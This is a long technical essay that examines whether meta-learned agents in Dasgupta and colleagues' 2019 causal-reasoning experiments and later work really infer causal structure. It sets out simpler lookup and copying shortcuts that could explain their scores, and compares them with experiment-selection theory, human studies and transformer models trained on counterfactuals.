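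The workshop paper makes a more limited claim than the main paper, and its wording fits the results better. In the workshop paper, Dasgupta and colleagues write that the agents learn "a form of causal reasoning", and that their behaviour without interventions is consistent with learning about cause and effect "to some extent". They add that the conditional agent falls short of full causal reasoning. In a footnote, they connect do-calculus with cases where the graph is known and note that their agent has to identify the graph at the same time.

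## Does the agent learn which interventions to make, and what does it do with the results?

In their second 2019 experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues let the agent set a node to 5 at each of the four information steps and see how the other nodes responded. They compared this interventional agent with the conditional agent, the optimal cause-effect baseline (the best average score possible when the graph is known), and an agent whose interventions the environment picked at random.

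Over all test episodes, the interventional agent earned slightly more than the conditional one, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06). The difference was much clearer in episodes where the quiz node shared a hidden confounder with another node (p = 10⁻⁵). This is expected in theory, since only an intervention removes the confounder's influence. The weak overall difference is harder to explain. Based on the published probabilities, the hidden node should influence both the quiz node and at least one other visible node in about 64% of quizzes, so a clear advantage in those should also show up in the total.

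The two papers disagree about the remaining episodes. According to the main paper, the interventional agent did better only in episodes with hidden confounding. In the workshop paper, Dasgupta and colleagues report that it also did better in unconfounded episodes and came close to the best possible score in both groups.

The interventional agent also earned significantly more reward than the agent with random interventions. The main paper concludes that the interventional agent makes "tailored, non-random choices" about what to set. This conclusion and the conclusion that the agent reasons about causes both depend on whether a simpler procedure could have earned the same scores.

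### A strategy that needs no graph

The simplest candidate is the lookup strategy, which works because the quiz only reverses the signs of earlier readings. An agent can set each of the four nodes once, remember the four rows of readings, and in the quiz pick the lowest entry of the matching row. In the worked episode this gives the following results:

| Quiz | Remembered row (A, B, C, D) | Lowest entry | Average reward |
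|---|---|---|---|
| do(A = −5) | 5, 5, 0, −5 | D | 5 |
| do(B = −5) | 0, 5, −5, 0 | C | 5 |
| do(C = −5) | 0, 0, 5, 0 | A, B or D | 0 |
| do(D = −5) | 0, 0, 0, 5 | A, B or C | 0 |

The average is 2.5, the same as for someone who knows the true graph, and this holds for nearly any graph in the task. Because all weights are −1, 0 or 1, the average response to an intervention is always a multiple of 5, while the noise in a reading has a standard deviation below 1 and usually far below. An agent that looks up its answers would almost never confuse two nodes that differ, so its average score would practically equal the optimal cause-effect baseline. This is a calculation from the published set-up, not a result Dasgupta's group reported.

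The strategy requires little memory because, for each node it has set, the agent only has to remember which other node had the lowest value. It never has to work out that A influences C both directly and through B, which would require comparing two rows.

A lookup strategy would also produce the result on hidden confounders. Setting B cuts the arrow from the hidden node into B, so the row for B contains only B's effects. An agent that applied the same strategy to conditional samples would lose reward where a confounder makes the correlation misleading. The interventional agent's lead in confounded episodes therefore shows that it received better data and used it, but not that it worked out where the confounder was. Testing on held-out graphs doesn't separate the two explanations, because lookup works equally well on new graphs.

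Looking up the result of an experiment is still a sound way to predict the effect of an action. A doctor can learn from a medical trial that a drug helps without knowing how it works. The agent had to learn from reward alone that it should experiment, what it should remember, and that it should reverse the signs. But a high score on this quiz is not evidence that the agent knows which arrows the graph contains.

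Some indirect evidence suggests that the agent looked up its answers. In the workshop paper, the conditional agent scored lower than the interventional agent even without hidden confounding, although its data were in theory good enough for the correct inference. Dasgupta's group suggests that the sign reversal may be the reason, since it lets the interventional agent answer from a single remembered row. This gap would be less expected if the agents worked out the graph from their data. It could still appear, though, because conditional samples also make the graph harder to work out.

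The researchers also tested non-linear graphs, where reversing the signs gives the wrong answer. In these graphs, a parent with value X contributes a multiple of X + X² instead of a multiple of X. If the interventions were still 5 in the information phase and −5 in the quiz, a node whose only parent is the one the agent set, with a weight of 1, averages 30 in the information phase and 20 in the quiz. In a chain with weights of 1, the next node averages about 930 and then 420. The numbers change, but their signs and order stay the same. At least in simple graphs like these, an agent could still look up its answer by picking the highest entry in the row instead of the lowest, so the experiment doesn't rule out that strategy.

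A quiz that sets two nodes at once would be a better test. If the environment set both A and B to −5 in the worked episode, C would average 0, because A lowers it by 5 and B raises it by 5, and D would average 5. An agent that flipped the signs in the rows for A and B and added them would expect 5 for both C and D. It would count B's influence on C twice, since the row for A already includes the path through B. An agent that knew the arrows would pick D every time. The 2019 quizzes always set a single node, one that the agent could have set itself.

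### What random interventions miss

Four random picks miss the quiz node in 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of episodes, and on average they cover 4 × (1 − 0.32) = 2.7 different nodes. An agent that relies on lookup would then have the row it needs in only 68% of episodes. In the rest, it could do no better than guess among the three nodes that the environment did not set, which earns about 0 on average over all graphs, so it would score about 68% of the maximum. An agent that set each node once, in the same order in every episode, would score close to 100%. These figures are again calculations from the published set-up. Covering each node once would therefore be enough to explain a large advantage over random interventions. The agent's choices are clearly not random, but the scores do not show that they depend on the graph.

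The episodes in which the random picks miss the quiz node could reveal whether the agent does more than look up. Suppose that in the worked episode the picks covered A, B and D but not C, and the quiz sets C to −5. There is no row for C, but the other rows contain some information about it:

- Setting B moved C, and setting A moved B. Since the graph has no cycles, C cannot influence A or B, so it can only influence D.
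- Call the weights of the arrows from A, B and C into D a, b and c. When B was 5, C was −5 and D was 0, so 5b − 5c = 0, which means b = c.
- When A was 5, B was also 5, C was 0 and D was −5, so 5a + 5b = −5, which means a + b = −1.
- With weights of −1, 0 or 1, either a = −1 and b = c = 0, or a = 0 and b = c = −1.

In the quiz, D will therefore average either 0 or 5, and A and B will average 0. If 0 and 5 are equally likely, picking D earns 2.5 on average, while guessing among the three nodes earns 0.83. D is 0 in this graph, but over many graphs an agent that compared rows would earn clearly more than one that guessed. Neither paper splits the random agent's score by whether its interventions covered the quiz node.

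Another useful comparison would be a round-robin policy, which sets every node once in a fixed or shuffled order. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) included one in a different task. The learner is given the causal graph of a five-node system and has to estimate the equations. A small language model proposes the interventions and is trained to favour those that reduce the learner's error more than others do. The median final error was 0.61 with the trained policy, 2.09 with round-robin and 2.21 with random interventions.

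In that task, learned choices helped a lot, although coverage barely did. The policy made 99.8% of its interventions on the two parents of a collider, whose equation was hard to learn because it depended on both. Some variety was still necessary, because when Cooper and Velasquez removed the reward for it, the policy settled on a single node and the average error rose to 2.82, worse than with random interventions. The trained policy's results also varied a lot over its five runs, with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.73. The researchers tuned it to one system with a known graph, so unlike the 2019 agents, it did not have to learn a general way of investigating new graphs.

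### When does adaptive choice help?

Experimentation is adaptive if the next intervention depends on the results so far. It would be good evidence of this if the agent scored well with fewer interventions than there are nodes, or if its next choice changed with the last outcome. The 2019 papers do not report which nodes the agent set or in what order, so whether its choices changed with outcomes is unknown. Adapting would also add little reward for training to reinforce, because with four steps for four visible nodes, a fixed order already earns practically the maximum.

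Mathematical results on the number of experiments needed to identify a causal graph explain why four steps are ample. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) consider an investigator who starts with no knowledge of the graph but learns from each experiment exactly which variables are independent. If there are no hidden confounders, N − 1 experiments on single variables are enough to identify any graph with N variables. In the worst case, choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not reduce this number.

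The result comes from considering variables in pairs. Setting X reveals whether X influences Y but not whether Y influences X, because it cuts any arrow into X. The investigator therefore needs a second test of the same pair. This can be an experiment that sets Y, or one that leaves both variables alone and shows whether they are connected. The second option saves an experiment because the last variable never needs to be set. Earlier experiments have already shown what it is connected to.

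This option is unavailable when there are hidden confounders, since two variables that were not intervened on may be correlated only because of a confounder. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments always suffice in this case. The exact condition for linear systems, given in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013), is that for every ordered pair of variables, the first is set and the second observed in some experiment. If each experiment sets only one variable, the investigator has to set every variable once, so four visible nodes require four interventions, the number Dasgupta's group gave its agents.

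The condition covers systems with cycles and any weights, but the 2019 graphs have no cycles, and each weight has one of three values. The bounds of Eberhardt and colleagues do not apply to an agent that has learned these restrictions from the training distribution, and it may need fewer experiments.

Even without prior knowledge, many graphs take fewer experiments to identify than the worst case. Hyttinen and colleagues give the example of a chain, Z → Y → X, with no hidden variables. An investigator who happens to start by setting Z can identify the whole graph with one experiment. One who starts with X learns that X influences nothing and that Y and Z are connected, but not in which direction. A second experiment, setting Y, then identifies the rest of the graph. Given the results so far, a good sequential strategy chooses the next experiment to leave as few possible graphs as it can.

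A shorter information phase would show whether the agent can choose interventions based on earlier results. Suppose it had only three interventions in the worked episode and had used two of them on A and B. C responded to B, and B responded to A, so C can influence only D. D responded to A, but might still influence B or C. The agent should therefore use its last intervention on D, because leaving C untested leaves less uncertainty than leaving D untested. If C and D had swapped places in the graph, the agent should intervene on C instead. An agent that always intervened in the same order could not make the right choice in both graphs.

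Even fewer experiments are enough if each one can set several variables at once. Eberhardt and colleagues proved that, without hidden confounders, log₂(N) + 1 such experiments are enough for N variables, which means five instead of 15 for 16 variables. The 2019 agents could set only one node at a time. Changing the reward can also encourage informative choices. *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a policy that earns reward whenever an intervention improves an estimate of the graph.

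### How people choose interventions

Psychologists who study the same problem in people record which interventions a person makes as well as how well the person does in the end. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* (2020) summarizes earlier findings that people's interventions are often moderately efficient in how much information they yield.

Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2015), in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, asked 139 people to find the arrows between three nodes that could be on or off. Each participant worked on five such systems and had 12 tests for each. In each test, they could hold any of the nodes on or off and see which others came on. An arrow worked 80% of the time, and nodes also came on by themselves 10% of the time.

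To judge people's interventions separately from their conclusions, the researchers calculated the best score that each person's evidence allowed. This averaged 13.4 out of 15, compared with 11.6 for random interventions and 14.1 to 14.6 for simulated learners that chose efficiently. People therefore chose interventions better than chance but less well than the efficient learners.

About 74% of people's interventions turned on one node and left the others free. The simulated learners also started this way, because these tests are most useful when little is known. Later they more often used controlled tests, which turn one node on while holding another off. A controlled test can distinguish a chain, A → B → C, from a graph that also has a direct arrow from A to C. If turning on A still turns on C while B is held off, the direct arrow probably exists. This later shift suggests that the 2019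 information phase, with one step per node, may be too short for even an ideal learner to show much adaptive behaviour.

People made controlled tests only 7.4% of the time, less often than the simulated learners, but the rate rose as evidence accumulated. They also made more of these tests when the true graph was a chain or had all three arrows, two structures that are hard to tell apart without them. Nobody had told them the graph, so they must have been responding to what they had seen. The choices of the more successful participants fitted a model of a learner who seeks information but forgets much of the earlier evidence, and compensates by sticking to conclusions already drawn. An artificial agent's controlled tests would be easy to count in the same way.

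Not everyone looks for the most informative test. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, showed 105 people two possible wiring diagrams for a three-part computer chip and let them switch on parts to find out which diagram was correct. They compared people's choices with two strategies. One maximises expected information gain, which for an intervention a is

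EIG(a) = H(G) − Σᵧ P(y | a) H(G | a, y)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the diagram before the test, and H(G | a, y) is the uncertainty remaining after outcome y. The other strategy, positive testing, picks the part that should activate the largest share of the links in one of the diagrams.

The two strategies can lead to very different choices. For example, a chain, A → B → C, and a fork, B ← A → C, might be equally likely at the start, with links that work 80% of the time, as in the experiment. Positive testing favours switching on A, because all the links in both diagrams are downstream of it. But this usually turns on both B and C in either diagram, so the formula gives an expected gain of only 0.12 bits, where 1 bit would identify the correct diagram. Switching on B gives an expected gain of 0.61 bits, because C can then come on only in the chain.

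Coenen and colleagues found that a mixture of the two strategies described people best, and that the mixture differed from person to person. In a second experiment with 122 people, one group first practised on problems where positive testing worked badly. On these problems, a learner with one test would identify the right diagram 62% of the time with positive testing and 91% of the time with information gain. The other group practised on problems where both strategies worked about equally well. Both groups then faced the same new problems, and the first group relied more on information gain. A later version of the work, *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (2015), also found that time pressure moved people towards positive testing.

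People therefore adjust how they experiment to the problems they have practised on, much as the outer loop adjusts an agent to its training distribution. The value of an experiment also depends on those problems. *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making* (2022) compares two situations in which children test a set of switches. When few of the switches are likely to work, turning on several at once can be informative, and the best tests divide the remaining possibilities evenly. When many are likely to work, a test is informative only if it turns on a single switch that the child has not yet tried. The 2019 graphs are closer to the second situation, since on average they contain two thirds of all possible arrows, so setting each node once is a sensible policy. An agent trained on sparser graphs, with fewer steps, would have more reason to learn a different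 policy.

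## Does the agent answer counterfactual questions?

In the 2019 paper's third experiment, the quiz reused the noise from the last information step, so an agent could improve its answer by inferring that noise (abduction). For example, if the agent set D to 5 in that step and the quiz sets C to −5, the question is which node would have had the highest value if the agent had set C to −5 instead.

Dasgupta and colleagues found that this counterfactual agent earned more reward than the interventional agent (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵). They then split the test episodes by whether new noise could change which node had the highest value, which happens mostly when several nodes tie for the highest mean. The whole gain came from episodes where noise could change the highest node, and the two agents did equally well in the rest.

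An agent that uses the noise should show exactly this pattern, because the means in the 2019 quiz are multiples of 5 and the noise can hardly ever change the choice unless nodes tie. Only the ties therefore test more than reasoning about interventions. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) makes a related point about tests for language models, that a question phrased as a counterfactual is a question about an intervention if there is nothing unobserved to infer.

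### How much is the noise worth?

Knowing the noise earns very little extra reward. If two nodes tie and their values differ only by independent noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1, the higher of the two exceeds their shared mean by

σ / √π = 0.1 / 1.77 = 0.056

on average. With three such nodes the figure is 0.085. Nodes that inherit noise from their parents vary more, so the worked episode offers slightly larger gains. A, B and D tie at zero when the quiz sets C, and the highest of them averages 0.14. When the quiz sets D, the highest of A, B and C averages 0.12. The other two quizzes have a clear winner worth 5. By this calculation, perfect knowledge of the noise would raise the average reward on that graph from 2.50 to 2.56.

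The small p-value means that the difference between the agents was consistent, not that it was large. The workshop paper's scores can make the difference look large because they are relative to the best reward achievable without knowing the noise. Dasgupta and colleagues explain there that the gain in tied episodes looks very high because the best mean in most of them is close to zero. For example, if the best mean averaged 0.1 over a group of episodes, an extra 0.06 of reward would raise the score from 1.0 to 1.6.

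The counterfactual agent scored above 1.0 overall, so it must have used the noise, though it could have done so without full abduction.

### Copying the last observation

A node keeps its exact value from the last information step in the quiz if it descends from neither the node that was set last nor the quiz node. An agent can break many ties by copying those values. The cases below are calculations from the published set-up, not results that Dasgupta's group reported.

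Suppose the agent sets D last in the worked graph and reads A = 0.05, B = −0.12 and C = 0.16. The quiz then sets D to −5. D has no outgoing arrows, so the other three nodes keep these values. The agent should pick C, the highest, and will earn 0.16 without needing the equations or an estimate of any noise term.

Plain lookup fails here because it picks B, the lowest entry in the remembered row, and earns −0.12. It does no harm in the interventional task because the noise in the quiz is new. The counterfactual agent must have learned something beyond plain lookup, since it gained reward in the ties.

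Copying fails if the last intervention moved the nodes in question. Suppose the agent last sets A to 5 and reads B = 4.86, C = 0.06 and D = −5.10, and the quiz again sets D to −5. If the agent copied these values, it would choose B. But B was high only because of A, which now returns to its usual value near zero. Subtracting the effect of A leaves −0.14 for B. C stays at 0.06 because A has no net effect on it, and A itself averages zero, so the right choice is C.

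An agent could make this correction without knowing the graph:

quiz value ≈ last reading − average effect of the last intervention + average effect of the quiz intervention

The agent can calculate both averages from the rows it remembers, reversing the signs for the quiz intervention. Both are also multiples of 5, so it can find them by rounding. This shortcut separates the noise from the effect of the last intervention, but it treats each node's noise as a single quantity without tracing its sources.

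Breaking some ties requires tracing the noise through the graph. For example, a graph might have only three arrows: A → B (+1), B → C (−1) and A → D (−1). In its last intervention, the agent sets B to 5 and observes A = −0.15, C = −4.90 and D = 0.20. The quiz then sets A to −5, so C and D both average 5.

| Node | Last reading | Shortcut | Full abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −4.90 | −4.90 + 5 + 5 = 5.10 | 5 + 0.10 = 5.10 |
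| D | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0 + 5 = 5.20 | 5 + 0.05 = 5.05 |

A's noise contributed 0.15 of D's reading of 0.20 through the arrow A → D. The quiz overrides A, so that part disappears and only D's own noise of 0.05 remains. An agent has to know about the arrow to remove A's share. An agent using the shortcut picks D, while one using full abduction picks C.

Episodes of this kind would show whether the agent infers individual noise terms. Neither 2019 paper reports the ties separately according to which node the agent set last, so the published gain could come from copying, the shortcut, abduction or a mixture.

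The counterfactual agent also did significantly better than the version that intervened at random. Much of that difference could come from coverage, as in the interventional task. But here the order of the interventions also matters, because only the noise from the last step returns. If the last intervention is on a node with no outgoing arrows, it leaves every other node undisturbed, which makes copying more useful. The papers do not report whether the agent learned to do this.

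### Training on counterfactual answers

More recent networks have learned to answer counterfactual questions by training on correct answers instead of rewards. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in strings from a small artificial language. The strings described 59,049 linear causal models with four variables each. The weights were −1, 0 or 1, as in the 2019 task, but no variable was hidden.

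Each string named one of the models by a four-letter code. Some strings contained a sample from the model, usually under one or two interventions. Others contained one or two observed values and any interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable. For 1,000 of the models, the researchers left out all the counterfactual strings. On these models, the network's answers for the mean were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. The network could not have memorised these answers, so it had to combine what it learned about each model from samples with a way of answering that it learned on the other 58,049.

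The noise matters far more in this test than in the 2019 quiz. The observed values ranged from −5 to 5, so they often implied noise terms of several units, and a network that ignored the noise would make large errors. The observations also covered at most two of the four variables, so the network could not copy a complete earlier state.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal models inside the network. They trained linear decoders to read each weight from the network's internal activity. At the best layer for each weight, the decoders were right between 50% and 100% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In one example, the researchers altered the activity so that the decoder read a weight of 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to match the altered model. This is more direct evidence of an internal causal model than a quiz score.

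But this network learned what each code stood for during training, from roughly 3,000 sample strings per model. The 2019 agent learned about each new system within an episode, from four samples and with fixed weights. This network also did not choose any interventions.

In *CAFE*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that handles new systems with fixed weights. Given a table of observations from an unfamiliar system, one individual's complete record, and an intervention, it predicts a probability distribution for what that individual's outcome would have been. The researchers trained it on random causal models, mostly non-linear, with 3 to 64 variables. They generated each individual twice with the same noise, first without the intervention and then with it, and trained the network to predict the second outcome. Unlike the 2019 agent, it receives no experimental data and has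 to rely on observations.

The study includes a baseline that copies the individual's actual outcome. In two test systems the intervention does not affect the outcome, so copying makes no error, and the network's typical error was 0.01. In a system with a collider, the error was 0.57 for copying and 0.05 for the network, and in one with nine variables and weak arrows it was 1.07 and 0.14. The improvement was much smaller in a system where two causes are multiplied together, from 1.37 to 1.20. The network had the lowest error of eight methods on six of seven systems.

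A simulated production line shows why such a baseline is necessary. The network had to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it into place with a different force. For one force, copying was right 93% of the time and the network 98%. For a force twice as large, copying was right only 12% of the time and the network 100%. A high score on the first question alone would be weak evidence of counterfactual ability.

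Han and colleagues also tested a case in which observations cannot determine a treatment's effect. They built six linear models of a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X. Each model has a different causal order, but all six produce identical observational data. When T changes, Y stays the same in three of the models, changes half as much as T in two, and changes a third as much in one. The best answer is a distribution that gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The mean of the network's distribution was typically off by 0.46 with 50 observations and by 0.09 with 1,000. Two methods that estimate a distribution over graphs were off by 0.14 and 0.24 with 1,000 observations.

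Other networks from 2026 also learn from simulated counterfactuals:

- *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) trains on pairs of outcomes with fixed noise. Han and colleagues object that it needs the counterfactual values of all the other variables as input, which are usually unknown if the intervention affects them.
- *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a network that learns from the true values of counterfactual quantities in sampled causal models. It predicts a distribution over the possible values instead of a single number.
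- *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) trains on both outcomes for the same individual. It argues that networks shown only one of the two learn treatment effects less efficiently.

A network trained on the right answers can still learn a shortcut. Han and colleagues trained a second version of their network only on systems in which the treatment affects nothing except the outcome. It did as well as the original on test systems of that kind. But in one system where the outcome causes the treatment, its error was 1.20, compared with 0.00 for the original, even though copying the actual outcome would have been exactly right. The researchers explain that the narrower training favours a simple method, which treats the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes as the individual's noise and adds it to the prediction for the new treatment.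 This correction is much the same as the shortcut in the 2019 quiz, and it works only when the prediction reflects the treatment's causal effect.

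## Does it carry over to graphs built differently from those in training?

Every arrow in the held-out graphs of 2019 also occurs in training graphs, so only the combinations are new. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a harder test, in which one variable influences another that it never influenced in training. However, its agents learned by imitating an expert rather than from reward. Training raised the probability that the network would take the same action as the expert at each step of a recorded episode.

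The result still bears on agents trained by reward, because in a test episode both kinds of agent are given an unfamiliar graph, make their own interventions, and have only their memory for working out what the results mean. Lampinen and colleagues did not train a reward-based version for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether reward would teach a network the same skill. Duan's group found that a network could learn a better procedure from imitation than it had found through reward, which suggests that reward might do worse. Lampinen and colleagues expect the opposite, that agents with some active training will generally develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones.

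### A missing line of influence

The graphs have five visible variables, A to E. Each episode has a new graph with new weights and noise levels. Each variable has at most two parents, and the weights can take any value between −2 and 2. To compute a variable's value, the environment adds up the parents' contributions and the noise, then applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2.

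The agent first gets five steps to experiment. In each, it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees all the values before and after. The environment then specifies a goal variable, and the agent has to choose the intervention that will raise it most.

The expert sets every variable once, in order from a random starting point and with random signs, and then takes the best action for the goal. Its experiments follow a routine that works on any graph, so the network can copy them without learning anything about causes, but using the results to choose the best action is harder.

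In the training graphs, D never influences E, directly or through other variables, although a common cause can make them correlate. In the test graphs, E is the goal and D is the main influence on it. Lampinen's group tested graphs where D is the best variable to set and graphs where D lies on the path from the best variable to E. The first kind is probably harder, because no training episode showed D affecting E.

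The network's design also doesn't help, because each variable has its own inputs and actions, with no built-in assumption that D can affect E in the way that A can affect B. With a design that treated all variables alike, the new link would be much less novel.

The agents nevertheless earned close to the optimal reward, on the training graphs and in both versions of the test.

### Could a simpler strategy earn the same reward?

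A simple strategy can earn much of the available reward without combining any results. Take an invented test graph with only two arrows, D → B with a weight of 1.5 and B → E with a weight of 1.2. Suppose the agent happens to set D to −4 and every other variable to 4. Without noise, it sees:

| Intervention | B | E |
|---|---|---|
| do(D = −4) | −1.2 | −0.29 |
| do(B = 4) | 4 | 4.8 |
| do(A = 4) or do(C = 4) | 0 | 0 |
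| do(E = 4) | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, D contributes −6 to B, which the leaky ReLU shrinks to −1.2. B then contributes −1.44 to E, which shrinks to −0.29. Setting D to 4 is the best action because it raises B to 6 and E to 7.2, even though D appears to have almost no effect on E in the first row. To find this out, an agent has to recognise B's value of −1.2 as a shrunken −6, use that to work out the weight of D → B, and combine that weight with the effect of B on E in the second row.

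Lampinen's group compared their agents with four simpler strategies:

- Repeat the experiment that gave the goal variable its highest value.
- Find the experiment that changed the goal variable most, and reverse its sign if the change was downward.
- Fit a separate line from each variable to the goal, and set the variable with the steepest slope.
- Do the same with a single regression on all the variables, which controls for the others.

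In the example, all four would set B to 4 and earn 4.8, two thirds of the maximum. The last one gives D almost no credit because D acts only through B. The published list of actions also seems to allow setting E itself to 4, which would earn 4 without any experiments. An agent could therefore score well above zero on a new graph while missing what is new about it.

The researchers therefore also counted how often the agent's choice for the goal matched the expert's and how often it matched each of the four simpler strategies'. On both the training and test graphs, the agent agreed with the expert significantly more often than with any of the four. This is stronger evidence than reward, because two strategies with similar average rewards can still choose different actions in many episodes. The agreement on test graphs matters most, since training directly rewarded agreement with the expert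 on the training graphs.

The second of the four strategies is close to the lookup strategy that could explain the 2019 interventional scores. This second strategy always finds the best action in a linear graph without noise where each variable starts at zero. Lampinen's group also ran a fully linear version, in which the simpler strategies came closer to the expert, as expected. The agent still matched the expert somewhat better than it matched the simpler strategies.

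The comparison can't exclude every shortcut. If an arrow runs directly from D to E, an agent could multiply negative responses by five and pick the largest effect, without combining any rows. This shortcut would fail in the example above, where two functions applied in sequence shrink the effect. The published scores do not separate direct from indirect influence, so they do not show how often the agents correctly inferred indirect effects.

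### Learning without interventions

Lampinen's group also trained agents that could not intervene. One version went straight to the goal, and another first watched samples from the untouched graph. Both performed much worse than agents that could experiment, even on graphs built like those in training, though the version that watched first did better than the one that did not. Because the researchers removed interventions from both training and testing, these results do not show how an agent trained to experiment would perform if it could only watch during testing.

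The observational agents of 2019 could partly infer the direction of arrows from a few samples because the edge weights came from a short list and the noise was equal at every node. In this task, the weights are continuous and the noise levels change from episode to episode. This removes most of that information, so agents depend much more on their experiments.

### Choosing which variables to test

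Setting every variable once takes many experiments in larger systems, and scientists usually have some idea of which variables matter. In another version, Lampinen and colleagues used ten variables, of which only five were connected in any episode. The agent received a marker showing which five, and the expert experimented only on those. Training left out some of the 252 possible sets of five and some causal links, and the test combined the omitted sets with the omitted links.

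The agents soon learned to set each marked variable exactly once and leave the others alone, even for sets that were new to them. They earned high rewards and again matched the expert more closely than the simpler strategies. The two correlational strategies did very badly because, with so few experiments, at least one of the five irrelevant variables often correlates with the goal by chance.

The agent chooses its experiments based on the marker and would choose the same ones whatever the first results were, although the researchers call this adaptive experimentation. The study shows that a network can apply a routine for experiments to a new set of variables. It does not show whether a network can use the last result to choose the next experiment, a question the 2019 work also left open.

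### How much variety does training need?

With the original restriction on D and E, 1,277 graph structures could occur in training. Lampinen's group repeated the experiment with stricter limits and the same test graphs:

| Influences excluded from training | Structures left | Performance on test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| D on E | 1,277 | close to optimal |
| A or D on C or E | 428 | some generalisation, but weaker |
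| A, D or E on B, C or E | 195 | poor, with signs of overfitting |

The agents trained on 195 graph structures showed more signs of overfitting as training went on. They must have fitted the structures too closely rather than memorised individual episodes, since each episode had new weights and noise.

The stricter limits in the table left fewer structures to train on and also made the test graphs less familiar. For a test graph with D → B → E, for example, both arrows appear in the training graphs of the first two rows, though never together. In the last row, no training graph contains D → B. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agents needed more structures or needed to see more of the possible links.

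In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem with no causal graph. They trained transformers to infer a linear rule with ten weights from up to 50 examples. Each rule is a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. They varied the number of training rules and the size of that angle separately. Networks trained on a few rules fitted those and failed on others. Networks trained on many similar rules handled new rules within the training range but not outside it. Networks handled rules of every direction only when they were trained on many rules spread over a wide range.

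That last change came at about 120 degrees. This leaves less to generalise to than it seems, because most directions in ten dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a range of 120 degrees covers about 94% of all directions. However, some weaker generalisation appeared from 45 degrees, which covers less than 1%.

Goddard and colleagues also point out that an ideal statistical learner could not do this, because a learner that takes the training distribution as its prior gives every rule outside the range a probability of zero, and no number of examples can change that. The same argument applies to the graphs in which D influences E. An agent that had learned the training distribution perfectly would be certain that D can't affect E, and would treat any response as noise. Lampinen's agents used the response instead, so they cannot have been exact statistical learners with the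 training graphs as their prior, and they did well on these graphs because they had learned something less exact and more general.

This qualifies the idea that an agent's training distribution determines what it can infer. Variety in training also matters in other work on transformers. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found, in several kinds of problem, that more varied training shifted networks from memorising tasks to using a general method. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that variety can let a network solve tasks that had zero probability in training.

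There is less evidence of this kind for causal problems. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained transformers on counterfactual questions about a linear system in which X influences Y. More varied training lowered the error, including on test systems whose parameters came from a different distribution. But the arrow always ran from X to Y, so the result covers new weights and noise but not new graphs.

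For agents trained by reward, the closest evidence comes from a task in which the structure of dependencies changes. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026), agents had to make a goal object by combining and transforming other objects in the right order. They trained on some recipe structures and then switched to 256 new ones. The more structures they had trained on, the less their success rate fell at the switch. The rules for which objects combine stayed the same throughout, so an agent could store them in its weights, whereas in a causal graph task it has to discover the equivalent rules again in every episode.

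More variety also lowered the success rate when agents kept training through a series of ten task sets. With 16 layouts and 16 structures in each set, the rate reached 0.94 at the end, but with 256 of each it reached only 0.81. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agents kept improving on what the sets had in common and stopped learning what was specific to each. These agents' weights continued to change, whereas the agents tested on causal graphs had frozen weights.

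### Changing the equations

Lampinen's group also made two changes after training to how the graphs' variables respond to their causes. Adding a leaky ReLU to every arrow, on top of the one at every variable, made little difference, perhaps because the existing functions hid most of its effect. Switching from entirely linear graphs to the non-linear ones described above made more difference, but the agents still achieved over 75% of optimal performance.

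The agent's experiments explain part of this robustness. If setting B changes E and setting E does not change B, then B influences E, whatever the shape of the equation. The shape matters when the agent has to compare the sizes of effects. An agent used to linear graphs would take the reading of −0.29 in the earlier example at face value, set B instead of D, and earn 67% of the maximum. An agent could therefore score 75% by finding the right arrows but misjudging their strength, or by mostly following the largest change.

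In their non-linear experiment of 2019, Dasgupta and colleagues trained agents on quadratic graphs from the start. The interventional agent earned much more than the best observational agent, and more than the agent with random interventions. These results show that the training method works for a second kind of equation, but they do not show whether an agent trained on linear graphs could have handled the quadratic ones.

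*Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested its policy on new kinds of graph after training it by reward. The policy only chooses the interventions, and a separate network, AVICI, estimates the graph from the data. The policy was trained on linear systems with ten variables, in which every arrow was equally likely. On new systems of the same kind, the estimated graph scored about 76 correct entries in the table of possible arrows after ten interventions chosen by the policy, compared with about 72 after random interventions.

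Without retraining the policy, the researchers then tested it on scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many connections. They next changed the distribution of the weights as well, and then the type of noise. The policy beat random choice by a clear margin each time. When the variance of the noise was no longer constant, random choice came close to matching the policy. The policy also held up when an intervention shifted a variable's value instead of fixing it.

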